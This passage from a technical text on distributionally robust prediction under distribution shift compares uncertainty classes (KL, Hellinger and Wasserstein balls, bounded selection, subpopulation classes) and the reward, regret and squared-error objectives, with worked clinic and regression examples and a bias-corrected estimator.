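If we write each joint distribution as a covariate factor times a conditional factor, the logarithm in the KL divergence splits into a sum:

KL(T‖P) = Σ_x T(x) · ln[T(x)/P(x)] + Σ_x T(x) · KL(T(·|x)‖P(·|x)).

By the *chain rule*, a candidate's divergence from the source is the sum of two terms. The first is the divergence between their covariate distributions, and the second is the average divergence between their conditional outcome distributions, taken over the candidate's covariates.

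In the target clinic, 65% of tests are positive, compared with 50% in the source clinic. The covariate part is therefore

0.65 · ln(1.3) + 0.35 · ln(0.7) ≈ 0.046.

A ball of radius 0.05 around the source leaves only about 0.004 for conditional outcome shift. Among candidates with 65% positive tests, this allows a prevalence between 55% and 63%. The label-shift solution, with a prevalence of 75%, is well outside the ball. Its conditional divergence is 0.059 for positives and 0.134 for negatives, a weighted average of 0.085, which brings the total to 0.131. The other factorisation gives the same total. Label shift leaves X given Y unchanged, so the whole divergence comes from the prevalence and is 0.75 · ln(1.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.5) = 0.131.

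The same ball is also too large because it contains covariate distributions that the target inputs rule out. Among candidates with 65% positive tests, the error of the rule "ill if positive" is at most 24%. But the ball also contains candidates with the source's 50% positive tests, which the target inputs rule out, and for those the entire radius is available for conditional shift. Their error can therefore reach 34%, which is the worst case over the whole ball.

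Squared Hellinger distance is not exactly the sum of a covariate part and an average conditional part. For the label-shift solution, these parts are 0.023 and 0.043, which add up to 0.066, while the distance between the joint distributions is 0.068.

### Two balls with different centres

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the target inputs to provide a second centre. One ball surrounds the source P. The other surrounds the source-completed target P°, which pairs the target's covariates with the source's conditional outcome distribution. The class is the overlap of the two balls:

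C = { T : D_S(T‖P) ≤ ρ_S and D_T(T‖P°) ≤ ρ_T }.

Each of D_S and D_T can be KL or squared Hellinger. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar make three assumptions:

1. The loss lies between 0 and some maximum M.
2. The source and target covariates overlap in both directions, so neither population has kinds of patient that the other lacks.
3. The true target Q lies inside both balls.

Q and P° have the same covariate distribution, so the divergence of Q from P° is the average divergence between their conditional outcome distributions given the covariates. If label shift holds and both balls use KL, ρ_T must be at least 0.085 and ρ_S at least 0.131.

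With those radii, each ball excludes some candidates that the other includes. A candidate with the source's conditional probabilities but 80% positive tests is 0.054 from the source-completed target, which is inside the target-side ball, but 0.193 from the source, which is outside the source-side ball. With 30% positive tests, the candidate is 0.082 from the source and 0.253 from the source-completed target, so the target-side ball excludes it. Reducing ρ_T towards zero confines the class to distributions close to P°. The true target can then remain in the class only if its conditional outcome distribution approaches the source's, which brings back the covariate-shift assumption.

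The rule "ill if positive" has a worst-case error of 38% over the overlap of the source and target-side balls, compared with 43% over the source ball alone. For this rule, the whole improvement comes from the target-side ball.

Candidates are deliberately not required to match the target inputs exactly, because the target sample may be small or noisy. The inputs determine the centre P° and a minimum for ρ_S, since the source ball can contain the target only if its radius covers the covariate part (0.046 in the clinic). They give no minimum for ρ_T. The third assumption therefore remains untestable, and Kepplinger and Vidyashankar describe it as a modelling condition that the target sample cannot verify.

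### Outcomes that the source has never recorded

KL(T‖P) is infinite whenever T gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P. Suppose that, at every test result, 5% of target patients have a disease that the source clinic has never recorded, and the other 95% follow the source's probabilities. No KL ball around either centre contains this target, however large its radius. In squared Hellinger distance, the target is only about 0.051 from the source-completed target and 0.073 from the source.

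KL divergence stays finite in the reverse case, where the candidate gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs in the source. For example, if all patients who test positive are ill in the candidate but only 80% are in the source, the divergence at that test result is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22.

The choice of class therefore determines whether unseen outcomes are allowed. If both balls use Hellinger distance, the class allows them, but their total probability is at most ρ − ρ²/4, where ρ is the smaller radius, so they can add at most M times that amount to the worst-case risk. If the source ball uses KL divergence, it excludes unseen outcomes even when the target-side ball uses Hellinger. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar recommend this pairing when the source data are trustworthy but the target inputs may be corrupted.

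### Which guarantees cover the minimax predictor

For a fixed predictor h, suppose both balls use KL. The worst candidate, which Kepplinger and Vidyashankar derive with Lagrange multipliers, then has a density proportional to

exp(L(z)/ν) · P(z)^(1−α) · P°(z)^α,

where L(z) is the loss of h at z. The constants ν > 0 and α between 0 and 1 depend on the radii and on h. The last two factors interpolate between the two centres. The exponential raises the probability of cases where h does badly, and because the loss depends on the outcome, it changes Y given X as well as X.

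The minimax predictor minimises the risk under this worst candidate, and its guarantee concerns the exact distributions. If the three assumptions hold, the worst-case risk is at least the target risk, and with a KL ball on the target side it exceeds the target risk by at most

M · (√(ρ_T/2) + √(d/2)),

where d is the true average conditional divergence. For the clinic, with ρ_T and d both 0.085, this allows a gap of 0.41. The actual gap for "ill if positive" is 0.18, since its error is 20% under label shift and 38% in the worst case.

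The finite-sample bounds apply to a simpler, loss-agnostic method, which drops the exponential and weights source examples by the density ratio raised to the power α. Like ordinary importance weights, these weights depend only on x and leave the source's conditional outcome distribution unchanged, so the error bound must include d as a separate term. Even with unlimited data and α = 1, the bound allows the clinic's target risk to exceed the best possible by 0.41. The bound also requires the density ratio to be bounded above and away from zero.

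Kepplinger and Vidyashankar state that these bounds do not cover the minimax estimator. For the loss-aware version in their experiments, they alternate between fitting a predictor and updating the weights, which does not solve the minimax problem exactly.

### Wasserstein balls whose members match the unlabelled inputs

A Wasserstein ball can contain targets with inputs that the source never produced, but it may have to be very large to contain the true distribution. In the clinic example, with κ = 1 and both the test result and illness coded as 0 or 1, any ball that includes the label-shift solution also includes a target where the test is uninformative. The label-shift solution is 0.40 from the source, because 15% of the probability has to change test result and 25% has to change illness status. A target in which half the patients are ill, whatever their test result, is only 0.30 from the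 source.

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, a predictor that always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2 in every target. No predictor does better in the uninformative target, so always answering 50% is the minimax solution. Frogner and colleagues saw the same collapse on a breast cancer dataset with 20 labelled examples, at radii much smaller than the distance to the test data.

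Their remedy is to admit a distribution only if it meets three conditions:

- It lies within a Wasserstein distance ε of the labelled sample.
- Its covariate distribution equals that of the unlabelled data.
- The proportion of each label lies in a stated interval.

With the inputs fixed, candidates differ only in the outcomes they assign to each input. Assigning an outcome adds little to a candidate's distance from the reference distribution if a nearby labelled example has the same outcome, and much more if the nearest such example is far away. The class therefore assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes, and ε limits the average departure from this. A very large κ would keep the label proportions close to those of the labelled sample, which for the clinic would exclude prevalences of both 59% and 75%.

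Matching the inputs does not always help. An uninformative target with 65% positive tests is also 0.30 from the source clinic, so always predicting 50% is still optimal at ε = 0.40. If we add the condition that between 70% and 80% of patients are ill, the optimal predictor assigns everyone a probability of 70%, whatever their test result. Matching the inputs excludes more when there are many covariates, because a plain ball then contains distributions over inputs that look nothing like real cases. Frogner and colleagues often obtained useful classifiers this way when the plain ball gave none.

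They also assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population, so ε only has to cover sampling error. If the unlabelled inputs come from a different target population, ε must also cover the shift between the two. Whether ε is large enough then depends on outcomes that nobody has recorded. The interval for the label proportions also depends on those outcomes, unless it comes from outside the data.

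### Bounded selection

The source may be a biased sample of the target population, as when some people do not respond to a survey. Let S = 1 mean that a person enters the source data. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, let the chance of selection depend on the covariates in any way, provided overlap holds, but limit its remaining dependence on the outcome:

1/Γ ≤ Pr(S = 1 | x, y) / Pr(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ.

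By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(y|x)/Q(y|x). The condition is therefore the same band that Asiaee and colleagues use for trials, but its width is easier to interpret in terms of selection. For example, the label-shift solution requires a value of 2.6, which means that healthy people with a positive test were 2.6 times as likely to enter the source data as the average person with a positive test.

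For a continuous outcome, the worst-case distribution at each x gives the outcomes with the highest losses Γ times their source probability and the rest 1/Γ times theirs. The high-loss group makes up a share 1/(Γ + 1) of the source distribution. With Γ = 2, the worst-case expected loss is half the ordinary average loss plus half the average loss over the third of outcomes with the highest losses.

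If the predictor can take any value at each x, the best robust prediction at x depends only on the outcomes at that x, so it is the same for every target covariate distribution that satisfies overlap. As with importance weighting, the density ratio matters only for simpler models, such as a straight line or a small tree. The unlabelled inputs supply that ratio but no information about Γ.

Sahoo and colleagues argue against bounding selection on X and Y jointly. In their example, the outcome is 4 or −4 at one covariate value and 10 or −10 at another, and the positive outcome is twice as likely as the negative one at both values. The ordinary predictions are 1.33 and 3.33. With Γ = 1.2, the conditional class shrinks them to 0.8 and 2. The joint class leaves the first prediction at 1.33 for every Γ, because it puts the extra weight on the covariate value with the larger errors.

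They also expect the conditional class to generally need a smaller Γ than the joint class, since it does not have to account for shifts in X. The clinic is an exception because, under label shift, its four joint probabilities change by factors of 1.5 or 0.5, so the joint class needs only Γ = 2.

The bound becomes tighter if some of the target's outcomes are recorded. In *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès study patients who each receive one of two treatments, so the outcome under the other is missing. They assume a limit on how far an unrecorded factor can change the odds of treatment, and prove that the outcome distributions of treated and untreated patients with the same covariates then differ by a factor of at most Γ. If a share e of patients with covariates x are treated, the outcome distribution for all patients at x is between e + (1 − e)/Γ and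 e + (1 − e)Γ times that of the treated. With Γ = 2 and e = 0.7, the range is 0.85 to 1.3, instead of 0.5 to 2.

### The same target in differently shaped classes

To compare these classes, we can make each one just large enough to contain the label-shift solution and calculate the worst-case error of the rule "ill if positive". Under the label-shift solution itself, the rule's error is 20%.

| Class | Smallest size that contains the label-shift solution | Worst-case error |
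|---|---|---|
| KL ball around the source | 0.131 | 43% |
| KL balls around the source and the source-completed target | 0.131 and 0.085 | 38% |
| Wasserstein ball with the target's inputs (κ = 1) | 0.40 | 60% |
| Bounded selection | Γ = 2.6 | 52% |

This ranking does not always hold. If the target's probabilities of illness were 70% for positives and 30% for negatives, the overlap of the KL balls and the bounded-selection class would both give a worst-case error of exactly 30%.

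The classes also differ in how much change they allow in small groups. KL limits an average over patients, and a large change in a rare group adds little to that average. For a group that makes up 1% of the target and has a 20% probability of illness in the source, a conditional divergence of 0.004 allows that probability to rise to about 60% if nothing else changes. Bounded selection with Γ = 2 limits it to 40%, however small the group is.

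### Subpopulation classes vary only the covariates

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, want a model that works for every sufficiently large subpopulation of the source. Their class contains every covariate distribution Q₀ that could describe at least a share α₀ of the source:

P(X) = α · Q₀(X) + (1 − α) · Q₁(X), with α ≥ α₀.

The distribution of Y given X stays fixed. The worst-case risk is the expected loss given x, averaged over the share α₀ of the covariate distribution where that loss is highest.

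Suppose α₀ = 0.4 in the source clinic. For the rule "everyone is ill", the worst subpopulation contains only patients with negative tests, and the error is 80%. For "ill if positive", the expected error is 20% at both test results, so the worst case is also 20%. If subpopulations could also depend on the outcome, we could form one containing every patient this second rule misclassifies. These patients make up 20% of the source, so the error in a subpopulation of 40% would be 50%. Duchi and colleagues consider such joint classes too conservative, because they can select for noise in the outcomes that no predictor based on X could anticipate.

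This class needs no target inputs, which is useful when the future population is unknown. But once those inputs are available, they identify the target covariate distribution. The class still varies that distribution and fixes the distribution of Y given X, which the inputs do not identify, so no value of α₀ admits the label-shift solution. Duchi and colleagues accept that fixing Y given X can be too optimistic, for instance when predicting reoffending from the type of crime without recording income or location. For such cases, they propose an extension that allows for unmeasured confounding.

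### Covariates that only the source recorded

Sometimes the source did record the factors that drive the shift, and only the target lacks them. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, introduce DRUM for this case. The source data contain X, further covariates A, and the outcome Y, while the target data contain only X. They assume that Y given X and A together is the same in both populations, so

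Q(y|x) = Σ_a P(y|x, a) · Q(a|x).

Only Q(a|x) is then unknown. The class contains every distribution of A given X whose average distance from the source's is at most δ. The measure is the *energy distance*,

2E‖A − B‖ − E‖A − A′‖ − E‖B − B′‖,

where A and A′ are independent draws from the candidate, and B and B′ are independent draws from the source. It compares the typical gap between the two distributions with the spread within each.

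In the clinic, A could be a second disease that also triggers the test. Suppose 25% of the source's positives have it. The illness we want to predict is present in 50% of these patients and 90% of the other positives, which gives the familiar average of 80%. If half of the target's positives have the second disease, the average falls to 70%. For a yes-or-no covariate, the energy distance is twice the squared difference in proportions, here 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Half of the source's patients test positive, so if nothing changes among the negatives, the average distance is 0.0625.

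Fixing the distribution of Y given X and A limits the class even when δ is unlimited. Whatever the share of positives with the second disease, between 50% and 90% of positives are ill, so the class excludes the label-shift figure of 92%. If the stability assumption is true, this is an advantage over a ball around P(Y|X), because the class contains only shifts that a change in A could produce.

The target's covariates determine which values of X count most in the worst-case risk, but Li and colleagues average the energy distance over the source's covariates. If patients over 80 make up 1% of the source and 30% of the target, even a large change in A among them adds little to the distance. The class therefore permits much more shift in this group, even though it matters a great deal in the target.

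Li and colleagues apply the method to patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital. The American source data include response time, adrenaline dose and blood acidity, none of which is available in the registries from Singapore, Japan and Korea. In the American data, 19.3% of patients left hospital with good neurological function, compared with 3.1% to 4.2% in the three Asian registries.

They acknowledge that nobody can check the stability assumption at deployment, but consider it plausible here and note that differences in X and A could explain the gap in outcomes. However, they also list care after the cardiac arrest, which neither X nor A records, among the likely reasons for the gap. If that care differs between countries and affects recovery, patients with the same X and A will have different outcomes, and the true target may lie outside the class for every δ.

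## How the choice of objective changes the robust predictor

An uncertainty class does not determine a predictor by itself, because we also have to choose how to measure performance on each candidate target. For numerical outcomes and the mixture class, whose candidates are fixed-weight averages of the sources' conditional outcome distributions, researchers have compared three measures. For a candidate T and a predictor f they are

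- *squared error*: E_T[(Y − f(X))²]
- *reward*: E_T[Y² − (Y − f(X))²], the improvement over always predicting zero
- *regret*: E_T[(Y − f(X))²] − min_g E_T[(Y − g(X))²], the excess over the best predictor for that candidate.

With a single candidate, all three objectives lead to the same predictor because they differ only by amounts that do not depend on f. These amounts vary between candidates, so when there are several, they affect which candidate is the worst.

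To see how, let f_l(x) be the average outcome at x in source l, which we call the *source model*, and let σ_l² be the noise variance, meaning the variance of outcomes around that average. Write ⟨g, h⟩ for the average of g(X)·h(X) over the target covariates, and ‖g‖² for ⟨g, g⟩. If a candidate has conditional mean f_T and noise variance σ_T², then

- squared error = ‖f_T − f‖² + σ_T²
- reward = ‖f_T‖² − ‖f_T − f‖²
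- regret = ‖f_T − f‖².

All three objectives contain the squared distance between the predictor and the candidate distribution's conditional mean. Squared error adds the noise variance to this distance, while reward compares the distance with the size of the effects to be predicted.

### Two source models

Suppose the target has two covariates, x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a·x₁ + b·x₂ is then a² + b². There are two sources:

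- f₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, with noise variance 1
- f₂ = 2x₁ − 3x₂, with noise variance 9.

The sources agree about x₁ and disagree about the sign of the effect of x₂. Every mixture has a conditional mean of the form 2x₁ + b·x₂, with b between −3 and 1. For squared error and reward, the worst mixture is again always one of the sources, and the same is true of regret because it is convex in the mixture weights. The worst cases are:

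| Predictor | Lowest reward | Highest regret | Highest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ (best for reward) | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ (best for regret) | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 2x₁ − 2x₂ (best for squared error) | −4 | 9 | 10 |
| Always zero | 0 | 13 | 22 |

The predictor with the lowest worst-case squared error has a negative reward if the target resembles the first source. Its squared error in that target is 10, while always predicting zero has an error of 6. Predicting zero has a higher worst-case error because its error in the second source is 22.

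### The reward-optimal predictor is the mixture nearest to zero

Theorem 2.1 of Wang and colleagues gives the reward-optimal predictor for any number of sources. Let H again be the set of permitted weights, which can be any convex set. If the set of available predictors is convex and contains every source model, the optimal predictor is

f* = Σ_l q*_l · f_l, where q* minimises qᵀΓq over H and Γ_kl = ⟨f_k, f_l⟩.

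The matrix Γ contains the target averages of the pairwise products of the source models' predictions. Since qᵀΓq = ‖Σ_l q_l f_l‖², the theorem's predictor is the mixture with the smallest average squared prediction, or the one nearest to zero. Finding it is a convex quadratic program, which software solves quickly.

Wang and colleagues prove this by exchanging the order of the maximum and the minimum and checking that the exchange is valid. There is also a direct argument, in which f_q denotes the mixture with weights q.

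1. No predictor can guarantee more than ‖f*‖². One of the candidates has f* as its conditional mean, and the reward of f under that candidate is ‖f*‖² − ‖f* − f‖².
2. f* does guarantee ‖f*‖². If we move a small step t from f* towards any other permitted mixture f_q, the squared length changes by 2t⟨f_q − f*, f*⟩ + t²‖f_q − f*‖². This change cannot be negative, since f* is the shortest mixture. For small t the first term dominates, so ⟨f_q, f*⟩ ≥ ‖f*‖². The reward of f* under f_q is 2⟨f_q, f*⟩ − ‖f*‖², which is therefore at least ‖f*‖².

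The first step also shows that f* is the only optimal predictor, because any other one has a lower reward under the candidate f*.

In the example, Γ has 5 and 13 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. With weight q on the first source, the coefficient on x₂ is 4q − 3. This is zero at q = 3/4, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, the predictor is 2x₁, and its reward is 4 under every mixture. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping the associations that the sources share and removing those that vary around zero. If the sources' coefficients on x₂ were 1 and 3 instead, the predictor would be 2x₁ + x₂, which keeps the smaller coefficient.

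The robust predictor also depends on the target covariates, through Γ. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.25 in the target, the squared length of 2x₁ + b·x₂ is 4 + b + b², which is smallest at b = −0.5. The predictor becomes 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, with weights 5/8 and 3/8, and guarantees a reward of 3.75, whereas keeping 2x₁ would guarantee only 1.

The unlabelled data change the predictor but provide no information about the effect of x₂ in the target. The correlation affects the predictor because it changes how often errors in the two coefficients cancel or reinforce each other. The other two predictors stay the same in this example because the distance between the source models depends only on the variance of x₂.

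For linear models, *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) had already defined this predictor, using the same reward and the target's covariate distribution. Its simple form, a fixed-weight average of source models, relies on all candidates having the same covariate distribution. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimal predictor need not be such an average when sources keep their own covariate distributions, as in Group DRO.

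### Squared error favours the noisiest source

With squared error, the risk under weights q is

Σ_l q_l · (‖f_l − f‖² + σ_l²).

This is convex in f and linear in q, so a minimax theorem lets us choose q first. The best predictor for given weights is f_q, and substituting it leaves

Σ_l q_l · (‖f_l‖² + σ_l²) − ‖f_q‖².

The worst-case weights maximise this expression. Noise enters it directly, so a noisy source gets more weight even though no predictor can reduce the noise. With two sources and D = ‖f₁ − f₂‖², the expression simplifies to

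q₁(1 − q₁)·D + q₁σ₁² + (1 − q₁)σ₂².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

q₁ = 1/2 + (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2D),

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example D = 16, so q₁ = 1/2 − 8/32 = 1/4 and the predictor is 2x₁ − 2x₂. Its squared error is 10 in both sources.

Corollary 2.1 in the preprint by Wang and colleagues mistakenly has D in the denominator instead of 2D. The proof correctly derives 2q₁D = D + σ₁² − σ₂² but then drops the factor of 2. In the example, the corollary's formula would put all the weight on the second source and return 2x₁ − 3x₂, whose worst squared error is 17, compared with 10 for the correct formula.

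Their qualitative conclusions still hold, since equal noise gives equal weights and a much noisier source gets all the weight. But the noisier source gets all the weight only when the noise variances differ by at least D, twice the gap that the misprinted formula implies. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition for linear regression that agrees with the corrected threshold. The predictor would become 2x₁ − 3x₂ only once the second source's noise variance reached 17.

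Wang and colleagues also simulated two sources and varied the ratio of their noise standard deviations from 0.25 to 4. The squared-error predictor moved towards the noisier source, but the reward predictor was much less affected.

One advantage of squared error is that its guarantee limits the total error in the target. A guaranteed reward of 4 measures how much the predictions improve on predicting zero, but the total error could still be large if the outcomes are noisy. Someone who must keep total error below a fixed limit may therefore prefer the squared-error predictor, provided that the target's noise resembles that of the sources.

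That condition is easy to violate. Suppose the target has the first source's conditional mean but a noise variance of 20. The squared error of 2x₁ − 2x₂ is then 29, above the supposed maximum of 10. Rewards and regrets are unchanged because they depend only on the conditional mean. Freni and colleagues prove this more generally for populations with the same covariate distribution. The reward and regret guarantees extend to every population whose conditional mean is a mixture of the sources' conditional means, but the squared-error guarantee may fail if noise levels differ.

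### Regret leads to the centre of the smallest enclosing ball

The regret under a candidate is the squared distance between the predictor and the candidate's conditional mean. The predictor that minimises the largest regret is therefore the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the permitted mixtures. With two sources and no restriction on the weights, this is the midpoint of the two source models, here 2x₁ − x₂.

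With more sources, the weights minimise

qᵀΓq − Σ_l q_l · Γ_ll.

This is the squared-error problem with the noise variances removed. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2024) derives the same weights for predicting how a treatment's effect varies between people, and shows that only sources on the surface of the ball can receive positive weight.

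Extreme sources therefore affect the regret predictor most. Suppose a recording error gives a third source the model 2x₁ − 19x₂. The regret predictor becomes 2x₁ − 9x₂, and its reward is −95 if the target resembles the first source. The reward predictor is still 2x₁. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had pointed out that, in linear models, contaminated groups either leave the maximin effect unchanged or shrink it towards zero.

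A different kind of bad source harms the reward predictor more. If the third source's outcomes are unrelated to the covariates, perhaps because someone matched them to the wrong patients, its model is zero. The mixture nearest to zero is then zero itself, so the reward predictor ignores both covariates. The regret predictor changes only from 2x₁ − x₂ to 1.75x₁ − x₂.

### Restricting the weights

Prior knowledge about the weights can make any of these predictors less conservative. Suppose we are confident that the first source's weight is at most 1/4. The coefficient on x₂ is then between −3 and −2, and the reward predictor is 2x₁ − 2x₂, with a guaranteed reward of 8 instead of 4. If we are wrong and the target resembles the first source, the reward is −4.

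When the restriction is correct and tight, the reward predictor is close to the true conditional mean. Wang and colleagues prove that if all permitted weights are within ρ of the true ones, the predictor's root-mean-square distance from that mean is at most ρ·√L times the length of the longest source model, where L is the number of sources.

For reward, every convex set H gives a convex quadratic program. Regret is harder because we have to find the centre of the smallest ball that contains the whole permitted set. Wang and colleagues state that this problem is NP-hard for general convex sets, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. They cite Xia, Yang and Wang (2019). *Chebyshev Center of the Intersection of Balls* proves NP-hardness when the set is an intersection of balls, but it also shows that this case can be solved in polynomial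 time if the number of dimensions is fixed. The hardness result therefore matters less with five sources than with hundreds.

Zhang and colleagues give a solution for sets with flat sides, such as those that cap each source's weight. The ball only has to contain the set's corners, so we can treat each corner as a source. But the set can have many corners. With 20 sources and a cap of 10% on each, it has 184,756.

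The regret predictor also does not depend on how uncertain our best guess is. Wang and colleagues consider this a weakness, arguing that uncertainty should affect the prediction. Suppose our best guess is equal weights, which gives 2x₁ − x₂, and we allow the coefficient on x₂ to differ from −1 by up to 0.5. The regret predictor is 2x₁ − x₂, and it would be the same if we allowed only 0.1, because the centre of a ball does not depend on its radius. The reward predictor is 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ if we allow 0.5 and 2x₁ − 0.9x₂ if we allow 0.1. However, it is reasonable to stay with the guess if errors in either direction are equally plausible and equally serious.

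### How far the reward guarantee extends outside the class

Inside the class, the reward of f* is at least ‖f*‖² and so is never negative. For a target outside the class with conditional mean g, the reward is 2⟨g, f*⟩ − ‖f*‖². It is therefore non-negative exactly when

⟨g, f*⟩ ≥ ½‖f*‖².

Every member g of the class satisfies this condition by a margin, because ⟨g, f*⟩ is at least ‖f*‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward is also non-negative for any target whose conditional mean is within ½‖f*‖ of some member of the class.

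In the example with uncorrelated covariates, let g = a·x₁ + b·x₂. The reward of 2x₁ is 4a − 4, so it is non-negative whenever a is at least 1, for any b. Membership of the class is a much stronger condition, since it requires a to equal 2 and b to lie between −3 and 1. If the effect of x₁ in the target is half its value in both sources, 2x₁ does exactly as well as predicting zero, and if the effect is smaller, it does worse.

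When the correlation is 0.25, the recomputed predictor 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ has the same threshold, a ≥ 1. If we had kept 2x₁, we would need a + b/4 ≥ 1, which depends on the disputed effect of x₂. Using the target covariates therefore makes the guarantee less sensitive to unobserved outcomes, although we still cannot tell from the inputs whether a is at least 1.

When the covariates are uncorrelated and the target has g = ax₁ + bx₂, the regret predictor 2x₁ − x₂ has a reward of 4a − 2b − 5. If g = 2x₁ + 2x₂, its reward is −1, which is worse than predicting zero, while 2x₁ has a reward of 4. If g = x₁ − 3x₂, the regret predictor has a reward of 5 and 2x₁ has a reward of 0.

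Mo and colleagues extend the regret guarantee in another way, to populations that are not mixtures of the observed sources. They treat the sources as a random sample from a larger collection of populations and bound the worst regret over the whole collection. With K sources, the additional error is roughly of order (log K / K)^(1/α), where α is larger when populations close to the worst case are rarer. Doubling the number of sources nearly halves this error if α is 1, but halving it takes more than 16 times as many sources if α is 4. The guarantee requires the target to belong to the same collection as the sources, which we cannot check without the target's outcomes.

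### Is zero the right baseline?

The main objection to reward is that its baseline, a prediction of zero, is arbitrary. In the earlier example, similar patients recover in an average of 10 days at one hospital and 20 at the other. With no covariates, the reward-optimal prediction is 10 days, the average closer to zero. But nobody would predict recovery in 0 days, so improving on that prediction achieves little. If the hospitals instead recorded how many days before day 25 each patient recovered, the averages would be 15 and 5, and the reward-optimal prediction would be 5, which means recovery on day 20. The regret-optimal prediction is recovery on day 15 in both cases.

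Measuring outcomes from a sensible average avoids this problem, but a similar one can arise when a covariate is added to the outcome. Let x₂ be a patient's initial blood pressure on a standardised scale, and suppose the two source models for the change in blood pressure over a year are 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂. The reward predictor of the change is 2x₁. To predict the final pressure instead, we add x₂ to both models, which gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ − 2x₂. The reward predictor of the final pressure is also 2x₁, which implies a change of 2x₁ − x₂. The predictions differ even though the two tasks contain the same information. Mo and colleagues call the property that reward lacks here *regression equivariance*, and prove that regret has it.

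They also question shrinking effects towards zero merely because populations differ. In the example, x₂ has a real effect in both sources, but the predictor 2x₁ omits it. If the target resembles the second source, omitting it raises the squared error by 9 compared with the best predictor. More generally, if any mixture of the sources has a conditional mean of zero, the reward predictor is zero, however strong the effects are in the individual sources. By contrast, Mo and colleagues prove that no single source can determine the regret predictor by itself unless all the source models are the same.

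Zhang and colleagues compared the two objectives in simulations with ten sites, using zero as the baseline for reward. The reward predictor did poorly at several sites, and the regret predictor had the smallest worst-case error. However, they measured error as the squared distance from the true treatment effect, which is regret, so a method designed to minimise worst-case regret was likely to do best. The comparison does confirm that shrinkage increases error by this measure.

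Reward is easier to defend when the baseline is a predictor people would actually use. Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to any baseline h, in which case the optimal predictor is the permitted mixture nearest to h. If a hospital already uses a model, we can take it as h, and the new predictor will do at least as well for every target in the class. We can also fit h to a few labelled target examples. One limitation, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the procedure returns h unchanged if h is itself one of the permitted mixtures. This follows from the guarantee, since h might be exactly right for the target and any change would then make the predictions worse.

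The two objectives can also produce more similar predictors in practice than the objections suggest. Mo and colleagues prove, for linear models with equal covariate covariances, that the regret predictor's guaranteed reward falls short of the best possible by at most the minimax regret. In the example, the shortfall is 3 and the limit is 4, which is a weak limit because the best possible guaranteed reward is only 4. But if the coefficients on x₂ were 0.5 and −0.5, both objectives would choose 2x₁, and if they were 1 and 1.2, the reward predictor would be 2x₁ + x₂ and the regret predictor 2x₁ + 1.1x₂.

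## Estimating the robust predictor from samples

We have only samples from the sources and the target, so we have to estimate the robust predictor. For numerical outcomes, this means fitting a model to each source and solving a quadratic program. This method does not apply to categorical outcomes, which require an iterative algorithm. Larger samples bring the estimates closer to the robust predictor for the chosen uncertainty class, but that predictor usually differs from the target's true conditional outcome distribution.

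### Regression: a plug-in estimate and its bias

Wang and colleagues call their procedure Distributionally Robust Learning (DRoL). It takes n_l labelled examples from each source, N target inputs and a set H of permitted weights. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Fit a model f̂_l to each source, using any regression method.
2. For each pair of sources, average the product of the two models' predictions over the target inputs: Γ̃_kl = (1/N) Σ_j f̂_k(x_j) · f̂_l(x_j).
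3. Find the weights q in H that minimise qᵀΓ̃q, and return Σ_l q_l · f̂_l.

Errors in the source models affect both the weights and the models that we average. DRoL reduces the damage to the weights. Let e_l = f̂_l − f_l be the error of the model for source l. If we substitute f_l = f̂_l − e_l into ⟨f_k, f_l⟩, we get

⟨f̂_k, f̂_l⟩ − ⟨f_k, f_l⟩ = ⟨f̂_k, e_l⟩ + ⟨f̂_l, e_k⟩ − ⟨e_k, e_l⟩.

The last term is a product of two errors, so it is small when the models are reasonably good. The other two terms make up the main bias, which DRoL estimates and subtracts.

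We do not know e_l, but the outcomes in source l average f_l(x) at each x. The term ⟨f̂_k, e_l⟩ is therefore the average of f̂_k(X) · (f̂_l(X) − Y), where X comes from the target and Y from source l's conditional outcome distribution. Nobody has observed such pairs, so DRoL reweights the source's examples by an estimated density ratio ŵ_l:

B̂_kl = (1/n_l) Σ_i ŵ_l(x_i) · f̂_k(x_i) · (f̂_l(x_i) − y_i).

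The corrected matrix has entries Γ̂_kl = Γ̃_kl − B̂_kl − B̂_lk.

The residuals f̂_l(x_i) − y_i must come from examples that the model was not trained on. If a model fits its training data exactly, its residuals on that data are zero, so the estimated bias would be zero however wrong the model was elsewhere. DRoL therefore splits each source in half, trains a model on each half and calculates its residuals on the other half. For target inputs, it averages the two models' predictions.

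Take the earlier source models, 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂, with uncorrelated covariates. Suppose the fitting method shrinks the first model by 10%, to 1.8x₁ + 0.9x₂, and fits the second exactly. Ignoring sampling noise, the results are:

| Method | Γ₁₁ | Γ₁₂ | Weight on the first source | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact source models | 5 | 1 | 0.750 | 2x₁ |
| Plug-in estimate | 4.05 | 0.90 | 0.793 | 1.84x₁ + 0.09x₂ |
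| Corrected estimate | 4.95 | 1.00 | 0.752 | 1.85x₁ − 0.07x₂ |

The correction removes nearly all the error in the weight, but the predictor's distance from 2x₁ falls only from 0.18 to 0.16 because we are still averaging the shrunken model.

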